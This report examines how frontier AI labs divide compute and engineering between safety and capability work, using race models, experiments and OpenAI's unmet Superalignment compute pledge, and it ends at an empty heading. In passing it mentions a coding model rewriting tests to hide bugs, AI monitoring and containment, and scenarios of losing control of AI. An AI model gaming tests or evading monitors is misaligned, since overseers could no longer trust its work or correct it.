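# Safety buy-in at AI labs and the division of compute and engineering between safety and capability

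## What labs divide between safety and capability, and what buy-in means

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are probably the five with the most computing power. Each does two kinds of work, largely with the same chips and often with the same people. Capability work aims to make models do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Safety work aims to keep models from doing harm, including harm by people who misuse or steal them.

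Chips and skilled staff are scarce, so using more of them for capability work usually leaves less for safety work, and vice versa. The safety share is the fraction of a stated resource (compute, staff, budget or published papers) that goes to safety work. People inside and outside the labs disagree about what determines this share, especially about how much it depends on whether a lab's leaders and staff care about safety.

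### Compute

Compute is the processing power of the chips that labs use to train, study and run AI models. Labs publish little about their compute, and much of the public information comes from outside estimates such as *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. It estimated 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders have to guess how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

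A lab uses this capacity for research and development (R&D) and for inference, which means running finished models, mostly for customers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese developer. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. Denain and Wu compared the cost of the final runs with each company's total R&D compute spending, which the two Chinese firms had disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. They estimated the cost of the final runs mainly from the amount of computation and typical chip rental prices. Shares of the calculations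 performed would differ from these shares of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a final run.

A safety team's experiments probably compete mostly with other experiments for a share of a pool that managers and researchers divide project by project.

The split of compute between R&D and serving users varies by company and year. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from press reports of the company's spending, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) extends the estimate to 2025. Anthropic's figures come from its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to register its shares for public sale, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The US securities regulator does not vouch for the accuracy of such filings.

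| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving users | Origin of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | about $1.8 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports of investor documents that included projections for the last quarter |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about the same | Epoch AI, from reported spending |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion, including internal use of its models | $2.38 billion for paying customers, at most $0.64 billion for free access | The company's filing; Tom's Hardware estimated the R&D and free-access amounts |

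None of these figures isolates safety. A safety team's experiments are counted under R&D, and the programs that screen users' requests probably fall under the cost of serving those requests. Anthropic has since published its own estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which also proposes metrics for the public to follow, including compute allocation. Safety work took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

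The 6% figure covers one week and is Anthropic's own estimate. Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators who could monitor such metrics, but had not yet done so when it published the figure. If the 6% had held through the first half of 2026, and if "R&D" covered the same things in both documents, it would come to roughly $360 million, or 4% of Anthropic's total compute spending for that period. Neither assumption is safe, but the calculation gives a sense of scale and illustrates how the same safety work becomes a smaller share once the total includes serving customers.

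If a lab sets aside a fixed number of chips for safety, their share of its total computing power shrinks as that total grows. Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, the safety share would fall to a quarter of its original size within a year.

### Data and engineers' time

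Developers use data at two main stages of training. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns from a very large body of text and other material. In reinforcement learning (RL), it tries tasks and developers adjust it according to a score. Safety staff can work on the data for either stage. For example, they might remove documents on dangerous pathogens before pre-training, or write RL tasks that give a model a better score for admitting failure than for faking success. The main expense is the labour and compute needed to sort or produce the data, so a decision about data is usually also a decision about those two resources.

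Engineers' time has become harder to separate from compute, because researchers increasingly hand coding work to AI agents that run on the lab's chips. Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* series in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of such agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, had recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic estimated that R&D driven by AI systems took about 12% of its AI R&D compute in the same July week. A safety team of ten with a generous agent budget can presumably do much more than a team of ten without one. Outsiders usually compare labs by counting safety staff and papers, which doesn't capture that difference.

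### The kinds of safety work

Six kinds of work commonly go under the name of safety:

- Alignment work tries to make a model's behaviour match what its developers and users intend. An example is training a coding model to report that it could not fix a bug, where it might otherwise have rewritten the test to hide the bug.
- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. A researcher might build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and flags statements the model seems to represent as false.
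- Dangerous-capability testing asks whether a model could do serious harm if it tried, or if someone made it try. Anthropic had to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could automate the work of its own junior researchers. The model had reached the ceiling of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recounts. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.
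- Monitoring means watching what models do while they work, often with a second model as the watcher. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated the extra compute at roughly 20% of the inference compute it was watching, with large differences between workloads, according to the newsletter The Rundown AI. That percentage refers only to the monitored work, so it is not a share of OpenAI's total compute.
- Safeguards against misuse stop people from getting harmful help. A classifier that blocks requests about making biological weapons is one.
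- Security keeps outsiders from stealing a model, and increasingly keeps the model itself inside its permitted environment. Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### Where safety work shades into capability work

Much of this work also makes a better product. A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers then train it on example answers and people's ratings until it follows instructions. This training fits the definition of alignment because the model now does more of what its user intends, but it also turned language models into something companies could sell. A lab could defend counting it as either safety or capability work.

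Security also serves both safety and the company's commercial interests. Someone who steals a model can strip out its safeguards, which endangers the public. The thief also gets for free what the company spent a great deal to build, so even a company with no concern for the public would guard its models. But it might skimp on protection beyond the level its own losses would justify, and outsiders can't easily see where that level lies.

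Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, had trouble separating safety from capability when they tried to design a public account of how labs use compute. They classify any compute that makes models more capable as "capabilities", even when the same work also helps safety. They include data generation and filtering in this category, and concede that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases. Under this rule, instruction-following training counts as capability work, which shrinks the safety share. A lab that counted every project with some safety benefit as safety work would report a much larger share for the same activity.

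Labs may also differ on whether monitoring for misuse counts as safety work. In a sample disclosure that Dean and Larsen invented to show the format, 4% of compute goes to R&D with minimal effect on capabilities and another 4% to classifiers that check for misuse. A reader could fairly put the safety share at 4% or 8%, depending on whether the classifiers count. It could also be lower, since R&D that doesn't advance capabilities isn't automatically safety work. A safety percentage without a definition and a denominator is therefore close to useless for comparing labs, though it may still show a trend within one lab that keeps its method fixed.

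### Safety buy-in and who holds it

Safety buy-in is the weight that a lab's leaders and researchers give to safety when it means giving up speed, money or capability. Almost any company will pay for safety work that also improves its product, so such spending is weak evidence of buy-in.

Buy-in is most visible among leaders, because they set budgets and can delay a model. Who counts as a leader depends on the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which obliges it to balance shareholders' returns against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. After its share sale, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects the founders to keep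 running the company in practice. He notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Researchers have a different kind of influence because they choose which projects to propose and pursue, and many could find work at a rival within weeks. Leaders who want more safety research need people willing to do it, and they may lose some of their best staff if they try to reduce it.

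The engineers who run training and build products also need to buy in, because they have to adopt what the safety team develops. A monitoring system might add a fifth to the compute bill for a team's jobs and perhaps stop some of them halfway, even though the team's targets may have nothing to do with safety. If the engineers look for ways around it, the safety budget achieves less than its size suggests. Buy-in can also fail when a lab announces resources for safety but doesn't allocate them, as when OpenAI broke its 2023 pledge to give 20% of its compute to safety research.

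Public statements are a poor guide to how labs divide their resources and how committed they are to safety, and they can err in either direction. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share filing as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is roughly what one would expect in a document for investors. In policy debates, labs have an incentive to play up both.

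A lab's sacrifices are better evidence of buy-in, but even a real sacrifice doesn't settle whether the lab acted from conviction. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin had listed acts that seemed at odds with the company's professed concern for safety, including compute deals worth about $500 billion and heavy internal spending on faster AI research. Amodei countered with a list of costly choices, including aggressive filtering of biology questions, a delayed model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He granted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

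### Four explanations of the safety share

One view is that a lab's conviction about safety determines how much of its compute and engineering goes to safety. On this view, the technical problems are hard, but a well-run company that cares about the outcome can solve them, so it matters a great deal who founds a lab, who controls it and whom it hires. Anthropic describes its unusual governance as consistent with a commitment to safety, which only makes sense if who controls a lab affects how it behaves.

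Others think competition determines the split between safety and capability. They argue that a lab that slows down alone loses customers, staff and influence to less careful rivals without making anyone safer, so even sincere leaders end up near the industry norm. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic itself takes this position on slowing development, in that it would admit outside evaluators on its own but adopt the other measures only if they applied across the industry.

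A third group thinks that how widely labs adopt safety work depends on how burdensome and useful it is. They use the term "safety tax" for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. On this view, managers will ration monitoring if it adds 20% to costs, but they will use it nearly everywhere, without any change in their values, if the added cost falls to 2% or if customers refuse to buy agents that misbehave.

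The remaining view is that outside rules determine how much labs put into safety, or would if such rules existed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that laws requiring companies to describe their safety practices are no longer enough and that governments must play a larger part. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for risky automation of AI research. A lab that crossed one would face incentives to move resources into making that research safer, or into spreading existing AI more widely.

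These explanations can all be partly true, but some evidence can help distinguish them. If two labs in the same market and under the same laws give safety very different shares of their resources, competition and regulation can't fully explain the difference. If the same executives spend far more on safety a month after an accident than they did a month before it, they are more likely to have changed their estimate of how much neglecting safety would hurt them than to have changed their values.

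## Models and experiments on how concern for safety sets the split

Economists, philosophers and game theorists have modeled how much a developer would spend on safety, given what it values and what its rivals do. The models are crude, but they show how competition might interact with a developer's concern for safety, which is hard to see from a lab's budget.

### One developer with no rivals

The simplest case is a developer that has the field to itself. The following model is an invented illustration and comes from no published work. The developer puts a share s of its resources into safety work and the rest into capability work. It chooses s to make this quantity as large as possible:

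B(1−s) − wD·exp(−ks)

B is what the developer would gain by putting everything into capability. D is the loss it would expect from a disaster if it did no safety work, meaning the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. The weight w represents buy-in. A developer with w = 0 ignores the loss, and one with w = 2 counts it double. The parameter k measures how quickly safety work reduces the expected loss.

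Raising s slightly costs the developer B per unit of share and saves it wkD·exp(−ks). It should keep adding safety work until the saving has fallen to the level of the cost. That happens when exp(ks) = wkD/B, so the best share is

s* = ln(wkD/B)/k

If wkD/B is below 1, even the first bit of safety work leaves the developer worse off, so the developer puts nothing into it. The table starts from k = 10, D/B = 0.3 and w = 1.

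| Case | Best safety share | Expected loss that remains, as a percentage of D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 11% | 33% |
| Buy-in (w) doubles | 18% | 17% |
| Value of capability (B) doubles | 4% | 67% |
| Both double | 11% | 33% |
| Effectiveness of safety work (k) doubles | 9% | 17% |

The split depends on buy-in (w) and the value of capability (B) only through their ratio, w/B. If a lab's leaders came to care twice as much about disasters but the value of capability also doubled, the split would not change. Each doubling of w adds only about 7 percentage points to safety's share, so w would have to reach about nine times its starting value before a third of the resources went to safety.

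A developer with strong buy-in can still give safety a small share. When safety work becomes twice as effective, the developer puts slightly less into it and still halves the remaining loss. Because w and D appear only as a product, an outsider can't tell from the share whether a developer cares little about disasters or cares a lot but thinks they are unlikely.

The formula leaves out work that serves both safety and capability. It also treats B as fixed, but in a real market a rival could take much of B from a developer that slowed down.

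### What rivals change

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with all values equally likely. It then picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so s is no longer a share of resources but a probability. When µ is high, capability matters a lot and skipping precautions gains a team little.

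In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s·e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level of safety, or complete safety if µ is at least en. This is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

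Teams could reach that point step by step, as one trims its precautions, the others trim theirs to keep up, and the first trims again. This is what people mean by a race to the bottom, and it can happen even if no team is indifferent to disaster. If all the teams moved to complete safety together, each would keep its 1/n chance of winning and the danger would vanish. They would all be better off, but no team can bring this about alone.

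Putting µ = 2 into the formulas in the paper gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make the outcome less safe. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge about capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners. But when each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take most of the risks, so extra teams can make the outcome safer if skill matters enough, by making a weak winner less likely. And when skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability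 than only their own.

Buy-in enters this model through enmity (e), the ratio of what a team loses if a rival beats it to what it loses in a disaster. If every team came to dread disaster more, e would fall and they would all take more care. A change in only one team's attitude may have much less effect. When all capabilities are public, the leader can choose a safety level of up to ∆/e, where ∆ is its lead over the runner-up. Above that level, the runner-up would gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake. The e in this limit is the runner-up's, because the runner-up decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. A leader determined to win therefore sets its precautions by the size of its lead and the attitude of its closest rival, and its own convictions hardly matter.

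That suggests reducing enmity directly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by each firm to give away part of its profits if it wins, provided that all its competitors have signed up too. If each firm pledged half its profits to causes it valued as much as its own gains, effective enmity would halve. For two teams that know each other's capabilities and start at e = 1, the risk in the table would drop from 42% to 23%. Enforcement is the weak point, since a firm that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the contract.

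The 2013 model also assumes one finishing line and a large reward for crossing it first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, doubted that either assumption had to hold. They pointed out that late entrants often do well by learning from the first company's research and mistakes, and that AI companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely. If being first is worth little, a company has less reason to cut corners. They analysed companies as if profit were their only motive. They did not find this plausible, but used it as a worst case because other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, mostly push towards more care.

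### When cheaper compute raises or lowers safety

The race model treats capability as a matter of chance, but labs buy much of it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models each developer as buying compute at a market price and dividing it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss.

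The results depend on three exponents. Performance grows with the compute devoted to it, raised to the power β. Safety, measured as the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, grows with safety compute raised to the power α, but falls as performance rises, at a rate that depends on θ. A high θ means more capable systems are much harder to make safe, so the safety tax is high. A low or negative θ fits products such as self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were capable but unsafe.

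When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. If a developer doubles its compute and keeps the same split, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power (α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by 16% if θ is 1.5 and rise by 19% if θ is 0.5. Falling compute prices therefore raise the risk of disaster if safety gets harder quickly as systems improve, and lower it if it doesn't. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence for how performance grows with compute but much less for how safety does, so we can't tell from the model whether falling prices raise or lower the risk in practice.

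The model is also relevant to a common argument about buy-in, that the world is safer when the most careful lab has plenty of resources. Jensen and colleagues treat a developer as safety-conscious if it believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In their simulations, giving a developer cheap compute typically made disaster less likely if it was much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often made disaster more likely if it was only somewhat more so. A large enough subsidy to any single developer brought the risk close to zero, because the others could no longer compete and the subsidised one could afford to be careful. These results come from numerical solutions for chosen parameter values, so they show that these outcomes are possible but not how often they would occur.

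### Models of a lab's compute over time

A developer in these models makes its choice once. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, instead follows the split through a period of very fast AI progress. Gan starts with a lab that gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. With that split, the lab's AI systems take 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI along the way.

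The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan presents them as a scenario, not estimates. The 5% is also an assumption, though it is close to the roughly 4% of total compute spending that Anthropic's figures imply.

In this model, a regulator decides how much to expand safety research and who gives up the compute for it. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and no stage of progress may be delayed by more than a year. The best simple policy takes compute from customers and uses it early, because early safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage. This policy cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower starting risk. Allowing the regulator to cut capability research as well improves the result by less than a percentage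 point.

That last finding depends heavily on how much compute customers use. Slowing capability research does customers little harm if they would get little of the compute freed when the research ends, or if research already takes most of the lab's compute. Gan notes that in one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which fits the figures in Anthropic's share filing. For a lab like that, taking compute for safety from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers.

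The lab's own attitude to safety plays no part in this, because the regulator sets the goal. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs decide for themselves how much compute to give to capability research. Safety research is fixed at 5% of compute, and the rest goes to serving customers. The labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whoever arrives first, and a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out all three labs' stakes.

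The racing labs finish in 18 months. If a common rule set the research share that was best for all three together, the same progress would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1% instead of 75%. Forcing every lab to raise its safety share to 25% while the race continued would lower the risk only to 53.6%. One reason is that safety research has steeply diminishing returns in the model. Half of the learning happens without any dedicated compute, so quadrupling the safety share makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast. A single lab that holds back achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly slow down. The White House Accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race at all because it sets no limit on speed.

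Gan attributes most of the excess risk to the contest for the prize, and a smaller part to each lab bearing only some of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. The figure is 65% when Gan averages over both orders of removing the two causes, and 44% in the version with a 25% starting risk.

These percentages are less informative than they look, because Gan did not measure how strongly labs compete. In the model, impatience and the shared danger explain only a small part of why labs would put half their compute into capability research at such high risk, so Gan chose a strength of competition that would account for the rest. Any other reason labs might have for hurrying, such as a belief that the risk is far below 75%, would therefore be counted as competition.

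*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms, or a single planner, deciding once how to divide resources between speed and safety, with no third use of compute. According to Gan, the paper finds that when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed. This supports the idea that competition affects the split independently of anyone's values. But a one-time choice can't capture how safety knowledge builds up over months, which makes early safety work so valuable in Gan's models.

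But competition doesn't always produce a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes two profit-maximising firms that adjust their speed continuously while the world's safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves ahead of that knowledge. When the firms are equally advanced, both pause if they are only slightly beyond what is safe, but race if they are far beyond it. So self-interest alone can lead firms to hold back, provided they believe in the danger and safety knowledge is close to catching up. Because the firms can't speed up safety by spending money on it, the model helps explain when labs might pause, but not what share of their resources they would give to safety.

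### Disagreement about the size of the risk

The biggest omission in most of these models is disagreement about how likely a disaster is. In the 2013 race, every team knows exactly how much danger a given safety level brings, and Gan's racing labs all face the same known hazard. Real labs and their staff disagree a great deal about the risk, which can matter as much as any difference in values. In the one-developer formula, a developer gives 11% to safety under the starting assumptions. If it thought a disaster was a third as likely, it would give nothing, even if it sincerely cared about the outcome.

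Jensen and colleagues come closest to an exception, since the developers in their model can disagree about how much a given amount of compute improves safety. But each developer knows exactly what the others believe, while real labs have to guess whether a rival that plays down the danger means it. According to Gan's summary, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) show that taxes on AI developers are insufficient when the developers have different beliefs about risk.

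Disagreement about risk can change what kind of game the players are in. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the case for racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. The paper is mainly about governments, but the same logic applies to companies. People who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

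Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject those payoffs because they think racing raises the chance of catastrophe so much that even the likely winner would be worse off. If they are right, racing alone is worth less than holding back together, and each side needs only enough assurance that the other will hold back. Otherwise, each side would gain by breaking the agreement even if it were sure the other would keep it. Two lab leaders who value human survival equally could therefore disagree about whether to race because they disagree about how likely racing is to cause a catastrophe. Better evidence about that risk might then move more resources to safety than an appeal to their conscience would.

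### People and language models in a race game

Experiments can at least check whether people behave as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online through Prolific, a platform for paid research volunteers. They paired them as rival companies and asked each to choose Safe or Unsafe in every round. The game builds on an older theoretical model, which *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) also uses, in which safe development costs more and goes more slowly. A Safe choice moved a company 1 step forward and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each round also paid the following amounts, in units worth 2 pence:

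| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. The company in front won 100 units, and tied companies split the prize. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

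From the second round on, participants chose Safe 36% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 44% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' two preregistered predictions, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference, and participants' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict how they played.

The 10% version was added later. Its participants chose Safe less often in simple comparisons, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for their backgrounds. The groups' backgrounds differed, with South Africans making up 69% of participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

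The players may have responded weakly to risk because one Unsafe move is enough to win. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would take the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who saw this had good reason to choose Unsafe at least once at any level of risk.

Players mostly responded to their rivals. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. This fits the step-by-step race to the bottom, but Fernández Domingos and Han found it by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one choice caused the next.

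The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is even weaker. In the full analysis, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often if both sides had played Safe in the previous round. This result was only just significant when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant without it.

The experiment is more basically limited as evidence about safety buy-in because it did not measure how much weight participants gave to a disaster that would fall mostly on the public. A setback harmed only the winner, who lost money, so a participant who cared about other people had no special reason to choose Safe. The gambling task measured only how willing people were to risk their own earnings.

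In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Safe 44% of the time, compared with 83% for GPT-5-nano, 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, 67% for Claude Opus 5 and 46% for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 17% to 27%. People varied widely, while copies of the same model mostly played alike. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

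The models may not have understood what they were doing, though. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the exact models and prompts they tried.

They also varied the description of the executive in charge of each company, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Among the models they tested this way, going from one extreme to the other raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The description was part of the prompt at every move, so the models were probably doing something closer to following company policy than acting on a concern of their own. This makes the result weaker evidence that a leader's attitude decides how a company behaves.

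## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, 2023–2024

In the models, a developer delivers the safety share it picks. OpenAI announced a safety share in July 2023, but within a year people close to the work told reporters that the company had delivered only a small part of it. Most spoke anonymously, and OpenAI says it had promised something different from what they expected.

### The announcement

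OpenAI launched its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that developers align models largely by having people judge the models' answers, and that people won't be able to judge the work of far more intelligent systems. The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. The team also planned to use AI systems to help people check other AI systems, and to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

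The plan could hardly work without a lot of compute. The team gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team and wrote the announcement.

OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways on the same page. Near the top, it said it was starting the team and giving 20% of the compute it had secured so far "to this effort". Further down, it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had already secured to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". OpenAI called the new team its main bet in basic research, but added that "we expect many teams to contribute".

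The first wording reads like a budget for a team, while the second is a budget for a problem, which other teams could also draw on. Leike moved from one to the other in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. He said the compute was for "this effort", then rephrased that as the effort of aligning superintelligence. The distinction probably seemed unimportant when the new team was the obvious recipient.

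Both wordings covered only compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. But Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post quoted by AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

### Refused requests for chips

Jeremy Kahn, the AI editor of Fortune, gave the fullest account of what followed in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). His half a dozen sources, who were familiar with the team's work, all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

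OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who needed more than their budget between reviews could request "flex" compute. According to Kahn's sources, senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and other executives, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. It seems that the team had to compete for chips like any other team. It would rarely have needed to request flex compute if OpenAI had set aside 20% of its compute for it. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

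In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, and it gave outside researchers millions of dollars in grants, according to BTW Media. But one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. The grants may have met less resistance because they took no chips away from colleagues.

A member of the team gave TechCrunch a similar account, according to OODA Loop, saying that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. That person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares that former employees had earned if they criticised it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,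 said the company had never used that power and was changing the agreements.

A specific figure appeared only in 2026, when a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI reported that the team got around 1–2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. The magazine obtained memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI, and it conducted more than 100 interviews, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Amodei had left before 2023, so his notes can't be the source of the figure. Neither Tech Brew nor The Decoder traces it to a person or document, or explains whether it is a percentage of the chips or of the calculations they performed. If it is a percentage of the chips, the team's share of computing power was probably even lower, since older chips are slower. The figure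 fits what Kahn's sources said, but no outside auditor has confirmed it.

### The departures and the end of the team

Sutskever, a member of OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman in November 2023, but when the staff rebelled he said he regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within days and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever never came back to work and had no role in directing the team after that, although he did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024.

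Leike resigned the same week. In posts on X on 17 May, he wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities and had reached a "breaking point". He said safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had "sometimes" struggled to get compute and that its research was becoming harder to do. This account is milder than the routine refusals Kahn's sources described, but Leike ran the team and made the complaint under his own name. He evidently thought the problem went beyond compute, because he ended by urging OpenAI's employees to bring about a "cultural change", as Fortune (2024) reported.

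OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. It said it had moved them into its wider research arm so that they would not be isolated. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw a possible case for this but granted that critics had good reason to doubt the new structure would give safety enough priority. Alignment researchers who sit with the people training the models may well have more influence on them. But the change also removed the one team whose budget anyone could have compared with the pledge.

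### OpenAI's later account

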